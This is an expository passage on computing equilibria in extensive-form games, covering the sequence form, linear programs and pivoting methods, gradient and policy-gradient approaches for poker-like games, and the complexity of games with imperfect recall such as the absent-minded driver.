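From here on, x and y stand for the realisation plans of players 1 and 2. The constraints are Ex = e and Fy = f, with all weights non-negative. In the game with three equilibrium outcomes, E and e are:

| Constraint | ∅ | L | R | RS | RT | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| L or R | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| S or T | | | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

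Both of player 2's information sets are initial, so in F both rows subtract the weight of the empty sequence:

| Constraint | ∅ | a | b | c | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| a or b | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| c or d | −1 | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff matrices A and B have a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. An entry is the payoff at the ending that the two sequences lead to, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way. If several endings share a pair of sequences, their entries add up. Each cell below shows the entry in A and then the one in B:

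| | ∅ | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | | | | | |
| L | | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | | |
| R | | | | | |
| RS | | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| RT | | | | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

For example, the payoff of 24 after R, S, right and d becomes 12, because chance goes right half the time. Blank cells are zeros for pairs of sequences that lead to no ending. The expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy, the same formulas as in the normal form.

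In this small game the sequence form is larger than the reduced normal form, with 25 cells against 12, although only eight of the 25 correspond to endings. It saves space in larger games because the number of filled cells never exceeds the number of endings.

### The linear program for zero-sum trees

Suppose player 2's realisation plan y is fixed. Player 1's best response solves

maximise xᵀ(Ay), subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

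If y is also unknown, the objective multiplies unknowns by unknowns. Duality removes this product. The dual program has one unknown in u for each row of E:

minimise eᵀu, subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay.

For any x and u that satisfy these constraints, xᵀAy ≤ xᵀEᵀu = eᵀu, so eᵀu is an upper bound on player 1's payoff. By the duality theorem, the smallest such bound equals player 1's best-response payoff.

The dual program is backward induction written as inequalities. For each move a at an information set I, a constraint requires u_I to be at least the payoff from endings that directly follow a, plus the values u_J of the information sets J that may come next. Minimising lowers each value that affects the optimum to the value of the best available move.

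In a zero-sum game, player 2 wants player 1's best-response payoff to be as small as possible. The constraints remain linear when y varies along with u, so player 2 solves

minimise eᵀu, subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

The dual of this program is player 1's problem:

maximise fᵀv, subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

The solutions of the two programs are exactly the equilibria, and both programs have the value of the game as their optimum.

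The small tree with the moves out, in, up and down shows how the program avoids complete plans. Let u₁ be the value of player 1's first decision, u₂ the value of the second, and q the probability that player 2 goes right. The constraints are:

- out: u₁ ≥ 3
- in: u₁ ≥ u₂
- up: u₂ ≥ 6q
- down: u₂ ≥ 2(1 − q) + 5q = 2 + 3q.

As in the normal form, the smallest possible u₁ is 3 for any q up to 1/3. But each inequality here concerns one move rather than a whole plan.

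For Kuhn's poker, player 2's program has these sizes in the reduced normal form and in the sequence form:

| | Normal form, 3 cards | Sequence form, 3 cards | Normal form, 13 cards | Sequence form, 13 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 65 | 20 | about 67 million | 80 |
| Best-response inequalities | 27 | 13 | about 1.6 million | 53 |
| Payoff entries | 1,728 | 30 | about 107 trillion | 780 |

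Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming can solve two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

### Two-player games that are not zero-sum

If the game is not zero-sum, both players' best-response conditions must hold at the same time. The constraints are Ex = e, Fy = f, Eᵀu ≥ Ay and Fᵀv ≥ Bᵀx, with x and y non-negative. A sequence can have positive weight only if its inequality in u or v holds with equality. This is a linear complementarity problem, which is harder than a linear program because solving it also requires finding which sequences get positive weight.

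The Lemke–Howson algorithm doesn't carry over directly to the sequence form, because it begins by singling out one pure strategy, which usually involves several sequences. Instead, von Stengel and colleagues use a related pivoting method by Carlton Lemke. They choose a starting realisation plan for each player and a number z that begins at 1. Along the method's path, each player's current realisation plan is z times the starting plan plus (1 − z) times a best response to the other player. When z reaches 0, only best responses remain, and the path has reached an equilibrium.

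In the two-person game above, suppose player 1 starts with weights of 3/10 on L and 7/20 each on RS and RT, and player 2 starts with probability 1/3 on a and 1/3 on c. The number z falls to 9/16, where L becomes as good as RS. It then rises to 60/77 before falling to 0 at an equilibrium with payoffs (11, 3). If player 2 starts with probability 1/8 on a instead, the path ends at the equilibrium with payoffs (4, 7/3). Another path for the first starting point leaves from that equilibrium. On it, z rises from 0 to 3/8 and returns to 0 at the remaining outcome, with payoffs (4, 3/2).

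If the starting realisation plans give every sequence positive weight, the method ends at an equilibrium that is perfect in the normal form. In a two-player game, this means neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

### The 2002 experiment

Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared this method on the sequence form and the reduced normal form. They used binary trees of depth L, in which two players take turns, starting with player 1. Before each move, the player knows every earlier move except the opponent's latest one. There are no chance moves, and the payoffs are random whole numbers from 1 to 100.

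If player 1 moves I times and player 2 moves J times on each path, player 1 has 2^(2^(I − 1)) reduced strategies and player 2 has 2^(2^J − 1). These trees are a fairly favourable case for the normal form, because a player's own moves rule out many later information sets.

Von Stengel and colleagues solved each game from 100 starting points. One gave all moves equal probability, and the others were random. Up to depth 6 they used 100 games per depth, so each method ran 10,000 times at each depth. The sequence-form averages for depths 7, 8 and 9 come from 100, 20 and 10 games, and the normal-form average for depth 7 comes from 20. They wrote the program in C and ran it on a 400 MHz Pentium.

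| Depth | Endings | Reduced strategies, players 1 and 2 | Sequences, players 1 and 2 | Normal form | Sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 and 2 | 7 and 3 | 0.001 s | 0.003 s |
| 4 | 16 | 4 and 8 | 7 and 11 | 0.003 s | 0.017 s |
| 5 | 32 | 16 and 8 | 23 and 11 | 0.017 s | 0.142 s |
| 6 | 64 | 16 and 128 | 23 and 43 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s |
| 7 | 128 | 256 and 128 | 87 and 43 | 25.4 s | 6.0 s |
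| 8 | 256 | 256 and 32,768 | 87 and 171 | too large to store | 49.8 s |
| 9 | 512 | 65,536 and 32,768 | 343 and 171 | too large to store | 464.3 s |

The normal form is faster up to depth 6. It needs fewer pivoting steps because each one replaces a whole plan, while a step in the sequence form changes a single move. At depth 7, the normal form took 20.5 steps on average, compared with 191.8 for the sequence form, but each step took more than a second, about 40 times as long as a step in the sequence form. At depth 8, the normal-form method would need a working matrix with about a billion cells.

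Normal-form times also varied more. The longest normal-form run at depth 6 took 15.0 seconds, while the longest sequence-form run took 5.4. Doubling the size of the tree multiplied the sequence-form time by about eight, so the time grew roughly with the cube of the tree's size in these runs, though this growth rate is not guaranteed in general.

The comparison covers one family of trees and one normal-form method, which stores the entire table. Von Stengel and colleagues argue that Wilson's method, which generates plans as needed, would also be slow because of its many best-response calculations, but they report no running times for it.

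Varying the starting point also gave a rough count of equilibria and of distinct outcomes:

| Depth | Equilibria found per game | Distinct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 44.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 98.9 | 22.4 |

With 100 starting points, the method can find at most 100 equilibria, so 98.9 at depth 9 means that almost every start led to a different equilibrium. The true numbers are probably much larger. Many of these equilibria differ only in moves that play never reaches. Most were pure or randomised at only a few information sets, presumably because the payoffs were random.

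### What realisation plans cannot express

A realisation plan does not determine behaviour where its weights are zero. For example, the corner (0, 0) of the triangle corresponds to the whole left edge of the square of behavioural strategies. This makes no difference for a best response, but the missing information is essential for equilibrium concepts that place conditions on behaviour at unreached points, such as sequential equilibrium. Von Stengel and colleagues note that the equilibrium their method finds is perfect in the normal form but need not be perfect in the game tree.

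Payoffs conditional on reaching an information set are not linear in the weights either. In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 2 and 0, the expected payoff given that the player has continued is 2s/r. This is 0 at (r, s) = (1, 0) and 2 at (1/2, 1/2), but at their midpoint (3/4, 1/4) it is 2/3 instead of the 1 that linearity would require. It is undefined at r = 0. Multiplying a condition on this payoff by r removes the fraction, but the condition then imposes no constraint when r = 0.

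A third limit is that the sequence form removes products of a player's own probabilities but leaves products between players. With three players, each term in a payoff multiplies three realisation weights, one per player. If two players' realisation plans are fixed, the third still solves a linear program. But the equilibrium conditions now contain products of the other two players' weights, so they are polynomial equations and inequalities.

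### Defining equilibrium in the sequence form

Researchers have mostly used the sequence form to compute equilibria that they define in other terms. Hou defines Nash equilibrium directly in realisation plans, for any number of players. Given the other players' realisation plans, G(σ) is the highest payoff that player i can get while giving the sequence σ a weight of 1. The realisation plans form an equilibrium if no player gives positive weight to a sequence whose G(σ) is below that of another sequence.

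In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 2 and 0, G is 1 for stopping, 2 for continuing, 2 for "continue, good" and 0 for "continue, bad". The definition therefore rules out stopping and "continue, bad", which leaves only r = s = 1. With payoffs 1, 1 and 0, it rules out only "continue, bad", which leaves the segment s = r.

Hou proves that this definition is equivalent to Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. The practical gain is modest, because he then solves the optimality conditions of each player's linear program, which one can write down without the new definition.

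To solve the equations, Hou uses a logarithmic barrier, as Cao and Dang do, but applies it to realisation weights. Player i maximises

(1 − t) · payoff + t · Σ (r⁰(σ) · ln r(σ) − r(σ)),

where r⁰ is a starting realisation plan and the sum runs over sequences after which the player never moves again. The path starts from r⁰ at t = 1 and reaches an equilibrium as t falls to 0. A second version applies the logarithm to the ratios of weights, which are the behavioural probabilities.

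Hou solved 20 random games of each size on a server with two processors and counted a run as a failure if it exceeded a limit on time or iterations. The table gives results for some of the sizes, with the two versions separated by a slash:

| Players | Depth | Moves per information set | Unknowns | Median time | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 49 | 5.2 / 5.2 s | none |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 97 | 21.4 / 23.4 s | none |
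| 3 | 7 | 2 | 193 | 157.2 / 121.8 s | none |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 385 | 1,048.0 / 988.9 s | 25% / 15% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 193 | 708.6 / 748.5 s | 10% / 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 241 | 150.5 / 159.2 s | none |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 221 | 307.6 / 322.0 s | none |

The two versions performed about equally well, and Hou gives no times for any other method. In the three-player trees with two moves, as in the trees from 2002, each player knows everything except the latest move. At depth 8, the two-player method took 50 seconds on a much older computer, while Hou's took around 1,000 seconds and sometimes failed. The comparison is rough because the programs and stopping rules differ, but it is consistent with the fact that a third player makes the equations nonlinear.

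### Why gradient methods can still work

Many learning programs adjust behavioural probabilities directly, in small steps that increase the payoff, although the payoff is not concave in those probabilities. They can succeed because the payoff is linear in the realisation weights, which are a smooth function of the probabilities. Researchers call this structure hidden convexity.

If every information set has positive realisation weight, a local maximum is also a global one. Suppose a better realisation plan exists. Because the payoff is linear, moving a little way towards that plan in a straight line raises the payoff. No denominator in the ratio rule is zero, so this small change in weights produces only a small change in probabilities. The original strategy was therefore not a local maximum.

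The argument fails where weights are zero. In the stop-or-continue game, let x again be the probability of continuing and y the probability of choosing good. When x is close to 0, changing y hardly affects s. At x = 0, the change of variables maps the whole left edge of the square to one point, and this creates the false local maxima on that edge.

With two players, gradient methods can also circle an equilibrium without reaching it. In the penalty kick, let a and b be the amounts by which the kicker's and the keeper's probabilities of going left exceed 1/2. The kicker's payoff is −4ab, so steepest ascent by both players changes a at the rate −4b and b at the rate 4a. These changes move (a, b) in a circle around the equilibrium at (0, 0). A common remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from each player's objective, such as a² from the kicker's and b² from the keeper's. The penalties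 turn the circle into an inward spiral.

*Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) studies hidden structure in general. Players adjust control variables, such as the weights of a neural network, which a known smooth map turns into the strategies of a well-behaved game. The method corrects each gradient step for the map's distortion, so the strategies move as if the players were following gradients in the well-behaved game.

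They prove three convergence rates after t steps:

- If the underlying game is monotone, a class that includes two-player zero-sum games with linear payoffs, the error of the average strategy is of order log t/√t.
- If the game is strongly monotone, as suitable regularisation can make it, the squared distance of the current strategy from equilibrium is of order 1/t.
- If the game is strongly monotone and the gradients are exact, the distance shrinks geometrically.

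In a test with 30 players deciding whether to visit a crowded bar, ordinary gradient descent never reached the equilibrium, while the corrected method converged exponentially.

These rates require the strategies to respond to the control variables by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Behavioural probabilities violate this condition when the weights are near zero. In the stop-or-continue game, the payoff's slopes in the weights r and s are −1 and 2. For r and s to change at rates −1 and 2, y must change at the rate (2 + y)/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

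*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) avoids zero weights by assuming that play starts in each of the game's states with positive probability. Two players move through these states, and each player's payoff depends on how often play visits each state and which moves the players make there. These frequencies play the role of realisation weights. Under this assumption, the paper proves that policy-gradient methods, which follow the payoff's slope in the move probabilities, find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

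The size of the distortion depends on this assumption. Converting frequencies back to probabilities can magnify a change by a factor of up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), where ρ is the smallest starting probability and γ is the discount factor for later payoffs. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 2,000 for ρ = 0.01 and 20,000 for ρ = 0.001. A game tree always starts at its root, so a method for trees needs another way to keep weights positive.

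### A policy-gradient method for game trees

In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) combine a lower limit on move probabilities with regularisation. Their method, QFR, applies to two-player zero-sum game trees with perfect recall.

Methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation calculate a move's value by multiplying its expected payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach that point. This value leaves out the player's own realisation weight. QFR includes the weight, so its value equals the slope of the payoff with respect to the probability of that move.

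The difference matters when a program learns from sampled plays. To estimate a counterfactual value from one play, the program has to divide the observed payoff by its own realisation weight, a step QFR does not need. If that weight is 1/1,000, the division multiplies the payoff by 1,000, and such large, erratic numbers make neural networks hard to train.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the first T strategies is within a distance of order 1/√T of the equilibrium of the regularised game, ignoring logarithmic factors. The distance is a Bregman divergence, a generalisation of squared distance. In the original game, the regularised equilibrium is exploitable by an amount at most proportional to the strength of the penalty. (Exploitability is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses.)

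The theorem does not identify which of the T strategies is good. Liu and colleagues suggest finding it by measuring exploitability regularly, which is easy in a small tree but infeasible in a very large one. The proof requires moves near the root to change more slowly than later ones, but Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate everywhere in their experiments and the method still worked.

Liu and colleagues tested QFR on Kuhn's poker, Leduc poker, a four-sided version of Liar's Dice and Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board, with 100 runs per game. QFR ended with lower exploitability than four of the five main competitors in every game. The fifth, BalancedFTRL, did slightly better in Liar's Dice, with an exploitability of 0.167 against QFR's 0.174. All four games are small, and the researchers chose the settings by grid search.

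### NashPG

A fixed penalty moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by working in rounds. In each round, the penalty measures the distance from a reference strategy, and when the round ends, the players' current strategies become the new references. At an equilibrium of the original game, the penalty no longer moves the players away from it.

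They prove that a version called IMMD, which solves each round's regularised game exactly, converges to an equilibrium and gets strictly closer every round. But IMMD uses mixed strategies, and the number of probabilities in a mixed strategy grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The theorem also assumes an equilibrium in the interior of the penalty function's domain, which for the usual entropy penalty means one that gives every plan positive probability. Kuhn's poker has no such equilibrium, because player 2 never folds a King in equilibrium.

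NashPG, the practical method, uses behavioural probabilities and sums a separate penalty for each information set reached in play. Yu and colleagues state that it has no formal convergence guarantee. However, the exponential size of IMMD may be avoidable. Its argument relies on a convex strategy set and on payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, and realisation plans provide both in a representation the size of the tree.

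Yu and colleagues tested NashPG on seven games, from Kuhn poker with 12 information sets to Battleship with at least 10³⁵. NashPG matched or beat the other methods in the four games where they could compute exploitability exactly, two of which have more than 20 million information sets each.

In the three largest games, they trained an opponent to exploit each strategy, which gives only a lower limit on exploitability. They also let NashPG play 1,024 games against each competitor. NFSP and PSRO train best responses to earlier strategies, MMD uses regularisation, and R-NaD also updates its reference strategy in rounds. The table shows NashPG's average payoff and the standard deviation over five training runs:

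| Game | Against MMD | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.153 ± 0.046 | 0.163 ± 0.041 |
| Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.149 ± 0.015 | 0.104 ± 0.064 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.174 ± 0.017 | 0.092 ± 0.008 | 0.107 ± 0.008 |

NashPG's average was positive everywhere, but its lead over MMD in Liar's Dice and Battleship is within the noise.

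Yu and colleagues also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm that NashPG uses. This could make R-NaD worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but it closed much of the gap to NashPG in the larger games. In those games, much of NashPG's advantage therefore seems to come from PPO rather than from its regularisation.

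## Imperfect recall: when no change of variables helps

Realisation weights make a player's payoff linear only if the player has perfect recall, in which case only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set. Without perfect recall, several sequences, each with its own weight, can lead to the same information set, and the player has to use the same move probabilities after all of them.

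In Strass's example, the player goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses A or B. If x is the probability of left and y the probability of A, the four sequences have weights xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y), so

w(left, A) · w(right, B) = w(left, B) · w(right, A).

Treating the four products as separate variables makes the payoff linear, but the variables must still satisfy this equation, which describes a curved surface. Dropping the similar equation in the stop-or-continue game is harmless because every mixed strategy off the surface has a realisation-equivalent one on it. Here the four plans lead to four different endings, so a point off the surface gives the endings probabilities that a forgetful player cannot produce.

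The normal form omits the equation, so it now describes a different problem. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, leave mixed strategies aside because a player who randomly picks a whole plan in advance and follows it has a kind of memory.

### The absent-minded driver

In an example Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, the normal form leaves out the best option. A driver on a road with two identical-looking exits cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Both exits belong to one information set, so the driver continues with the same probability x at each.

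| Ending | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| leave at the first exit | 0 | 1 − x |
| leave at the second exit | 4 | x(1 − x) |
| continue past both | 1 | x² |

The expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x². Its slope, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

The driver has only two pure strategies. Always leaving yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so no mixture of the two yields an expected payoff above 1. Neither strategy takes the second exit, because that requires continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, and the driver cannot tell the two exits apart. A behavioural strategy can take it by randomising independently at each exit.

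The driver forgets, but the second derivative of this payoff is −6, so the payoff is concave and steepest ascent finds the optimum from any starting point. The stop-or-continue player remembers everything and still has a payoff that is not concave, so forgetting and non-concavity are separate problems.

Steepest ascent can fail for other absent-minded players. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver who gets 6 for continuing twice and then leaving, and 0 otherwise. With continuation probability c, the payoff is 6c²(1 − c), which curves upwards for c below 1/3. The slope is zero at c = 0, so steepest ascent starting there never moves, although c = 2/3 gives a payoff of 8/9.

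The best probability can also be irrational. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a player who chooses left or right three times from a single information set. The player loses 2 after three lefts, 1 after three rights, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of left, the payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = √2 − 1. The expected loss there is about 0.34, compared with 1 for the better pure strategy.

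### A game without an equilibrium

With the forgetful driver, the normal form allows too little. With two opposed players it can allow too much. Philipp Wichardt published a zero-sum game in 2008 that has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in behavioural ones. Tewolde and colleagues retell a variant of it as a penalty shoot-out. The kicker picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before the kick. With the payoffs that Leon and colleagues use, the kicker gets:

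| Kicker's two choices | Keeper left | Keeper right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | −1 | 1 |
| right, right | 1 | −1 |
| one of each | −5 | −5 |

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the kicker picks left the first and second time, and y the probability that the keeper goes right. The kicker's payoff is

10x₁x₂ + 2x₁y + 2x₂y − 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 2y + 1,

the polynomial whose Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and −10. It is easier to read in the form

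(2y − 1)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 5m, where m = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is the probability that the two choices differ.

Suppose an equilibrium exists. The kicker can always get at least 0 by picking left twice if y is at least 1/2 and right twice otherwise. The keeper can always choose y so that the first term is −|x₁ + x₂ − 1|, which holds the kicker to at most 0. The equilibrium payoff must therefore be exactly 0, which requires m = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. But m = 0 only if the kicker is certain to pick left both times or right both times. Then x₁ + x₂ is 2 or 0, which is a contradiction, so no equilibrium exists.

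The term 10x₁x₂ is responsible, since it is the only product of two of the kicker's own probabilities. Against a keeper with y = 1/2, the payoff is −5m, and the kicker has exactly two best responses, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under perfect recall, a set of best responses may not be convex, but it can always be shrunk continuously to a point. A set of two separate points can't be shrunk this way, so neither Kakutani's fixed-point theorem nor Eilenberg and Montgomery's applies here.

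In mixed strategies, the kicker can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing one coin and picking the same side twice. In behavioural strategies, the kicker can guarantee at most −1, by picking a fixed side both times. The lowest payoff the keeper can hold the kicker to is still 0, so the two players' guarantees are no longer equal.

The nearest monotone game that Leon and colleagues found is 10 away from the original, measured by the largest change in any coefficient. Their solver lowered all seven coefficients by 10, but deleting only the x₁x₂ term gives a game that is just as close and also monotone. This second game has an equilibrium only because the kicker now loses 9 or 11 by picking left twice, so games with similar coefficients can play differently.

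### Every polynomial is somebody's payoff

A forgetful player's expected payoff is still a sum of products of move probabilities, so it is a polynomial, with powers wherever a path crosses an information set more than once. The probabilities at an information set with m moves lie in a simplex, the set of all lists of m non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The player therefore has to maximise a polynomial over a product of simplices.

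Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that the correspondence also runs the other way. To turn a polynomial with k terms into a one-player game:

1. Chance picks one of the terms, each with probability 1/k.
2. The player meets one decision point for every factor in that term. All the points for the same variable, in every term, belong to one information set.
3. Choosing "left" at every point leads to a payoff of k times the term's coefficient. Any "right" ends the game with payoff 0.

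For 2x²y − 3xyz, chance picks one of two chains with three decision points each, and the payoffs at the far ends are 4 and −6. If x, y and z are the probabilities of going left, the expected payoff is ½ · 4x²y + ½ · (−6)xyz, which is the original polynomial. The number of decision points is the sum of the degrees of the terms, so the game is about the same size as the polynomial. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to information sets with more than two moves.

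The tree can make a problem look harder than it is. In the construction for 1 − x + 2xy, the last chain can put the decision for x before the decision for y, which gives a game with perfect recall. If y comes first, the player has forgotten that decision by the time x comes up, but the polynomial is the same. Gimbert and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for whether a polynomial decomposes in the way that perfect recall requires. If it does, backward induction on the corresponding game with perfect recall finds the maximum.

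### Why the best strategy is hard to find

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding an optimal strategy for a player with imperfect recall is NP-hard. This can be shown by a reduction from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not s", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Chance picks one of the formula's m clauses. The player then sets the clause's three variables one at a time, seeing only the name of the current variable and forgetting everything before it. The payoff is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. Since the player has one information set per variable, a pure strategy is an assignment, and its expected payoff is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. The player can achieve an expected payoff of 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable, and the tree has only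 8m endings.

This player forgets but is not absent-minded, so the payoff is still multi-affine. Taking any behavioural strategy and switching to the best single move at each information set in turn never lowers the payoff, so some pure strategy is optimal. Deciding whether the player can reach a given target payoff is NP-complete. It is in NP because a pure strategy's payoff is easy to check. Switching one move at a time can still stop at a poor strategy, as in the agent form. With perfect recall, working backwards from the last decisions avoids this, but a forgetful player's information sets may have no order in which that works.

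The problem stays hard without chance moves. Hansen and colleagues replace them with an absent-minded player who makes 2k choices from one information set, in pairs. If both choices in a pair are the same, the game ends with payoff 0. Otherwise, left-right counts as the bit 0 and right-left as the bit 1. The k bits pick one of m = 2ᵏ clauses. If the player goes left with probability p, each clause comes up with the same probability, (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is at most 1/m². The player can reach a total payoff of 1/m only by setting p = 1/2 and satisfying every clause. Finding the best *pure* strategy in this game takes only linear time, because each pure strategy leads to a single ending when there are no chance moves.

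Absent-mindedness makes the exact problem harder still. Gimbert and colleagues prove that deciding whether an absent-minded player can get at least 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The latter problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the player's problem is NP-hard even with one information set and a tree three moves deep. Unless NP = ZPP, which few expect, no method can even approximate the best payoff to within a fraction ε of the payoff range in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

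These results rule out a general sequence form for forgetful players. A fast procedure that turned every such problem into a polynomial-size linear program would let us solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

### Certificates of concavity and optimality

Some forgetful players, like the driver, have concave payoffs, so one might first check for concavity. For one player and a polynomial of degree two, the Hessian is constant, so the check takes a single eigenvalue calculation. Leon and colleagues show that the check is NP-hard from degree three if the variables range over a box, as they do with two moves per information set, and from degree four if the strategies lie in a single simplex.

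Their way round this is to look for a certificate. Concavity requires that dᵀHd, the second derivative in direction d, is never positive. This expression is itself a polynomial in the strategy x and the direction d. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares obviously never is. Leon and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number λ for which

λ − dᵀHd = a sum of squares + terms that cannot be negative on the strategy set,

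where d has length 1. If λ is at most 0, the payoff is concave. Once the degree of the squares is limited, finding λ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Raising the limit gives better bounds, and almost every concave game gets a certificate at some finite limit. For the driver, the method returns −6 at the second level.

However, the limit needed may be large, and the programs grow quickly. Leon and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that sum-of-squares problems of degree 4 or 6 can have at most a dozen variables. Their own largest example has two players with one information set and three moves each, and a payoff of degree 8. Solving it took 37.5 seconds on a laptop, while two smaller examples took less than a tenth of a second.

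The same idea can certify an optimum directly. For the driver,

4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)²,

and since the right side is never negative, no strategy pays more than 4/3. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use such certificates to solve games whose payoffs need not be concave. For a single player who is not absent-minded and has ℓ information sets, a version of their method is exact at level ℓ + 1. The matrices at that level grow exponentially with ℓ, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem.

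They tested random payoff polynomials with three moves per information set, 50 for each size. The method certified the optimum in every case in the table, which gives average times in seconds:

| Information sets | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.62 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 25.1 | 2,084 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 1,695 | not run |
| 9 | 2,669 | not run | not run |

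Projected gradient ascent takes small uphill steps and moves back to the nearest valid strategy when it leaves the valid set. It reached the certified optimum from between 71% and 88% of random starting points, depending on the size. On some individual polynomials, it did so from only about 1% of starting points.

### Larger problems

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares methods on 61 one-player problems whose trees have up to 23 million nodes. In some, an agent cannot tell a test from real use. In others, a searcher must forget every unsuitable candidate for privacy reasons. The rest are random trees.

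The commercial solver Gurobi looks for a global optimum and proves that it has found one. Although most runs had a time limit of four hours, it finished on only 17 of the 61 problems, and none of those 17 had more than about 100,000 nodes.

The other methods search only for a first-order optimum, a strategy at which no small change raises the payoff at a positive rate. Without absent-mindedness, first-order optima are exactly the equilibria of the agent form. Besides gradient ascent, the study tests regret matching, which keeps a running total for every move. After each round, it adds to each total the payoff's slope with respect to that move's probability, minus the average slope weighted by the current probabilities. The next probabilities are proportional to the positive totals. A variant called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero. Neither version needs a step size.

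| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (gradient with adaptive steps) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

The test setup favoured the gradient methods, because the projected gradient could use the best of four step sizes and AMSGrad the best of 27 settings. RM+ was still often much faster than the projected gradient. On a test-or-real problem with 4 million nodes, both reached a payoff of 14.01, RM+ in 7 minutes and the projected gradient in 45. On a random tree with 13 million nodes, RM+ converged to 0.64 in under 18 minutes, while the projected gradient had reached 0.59 at the four-hour time limit. AMSGrad converged most often, but it converged more often than RM+ to a value lower than another method's.

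A first-order optimum still need not be a global one. On a random tree with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 25 minutes to prove that the best payoff was 0.53, while the typical run of every other method stopped at 0.50 or below. The study also constructs polynomials for which only one of regret matching and a gradient method finds the global maximum. For 16x²(1 − x)², regret matching overshoots the maximum at x = 1/2 on its first step, lands on 0 or 1, and stays there with payoff 0. A gradient method with small steps that starts near 1/2 finds the maximum. For a multiple of (x − 1/4)²(x − 3/4)², a gradient method that starts near 1/2 gets stuck at a local maximum with one-ninth of the best payoff, while regret matching jumps to 0 or 1, where the payoff is highest.

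### Forgetting only one's own moves

The one-player problem remains easy under A-loss recall, where every loss of memory can be traced to the player forgetting one of their own moves. Whenever the player cannot tell two points apart, the player's records of them are either identical or first differ in the move made at the same information set. Perfect recall is a special case of A-loss recall, which excludes absent-mindedness.

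The forgetful kicker has A-loss recall. Suppose the keeper goes right with probability 0.7. A kicker who could remember would follow left with left, for a payoff of 0.4, and right with right, for −0.4, so they would start with left. What they would do after right then doesn't matter, and the forgetful kicker can pick left both times. Someone who follows a pure strategy can work out which move they made earlier, even if they don't remember it.

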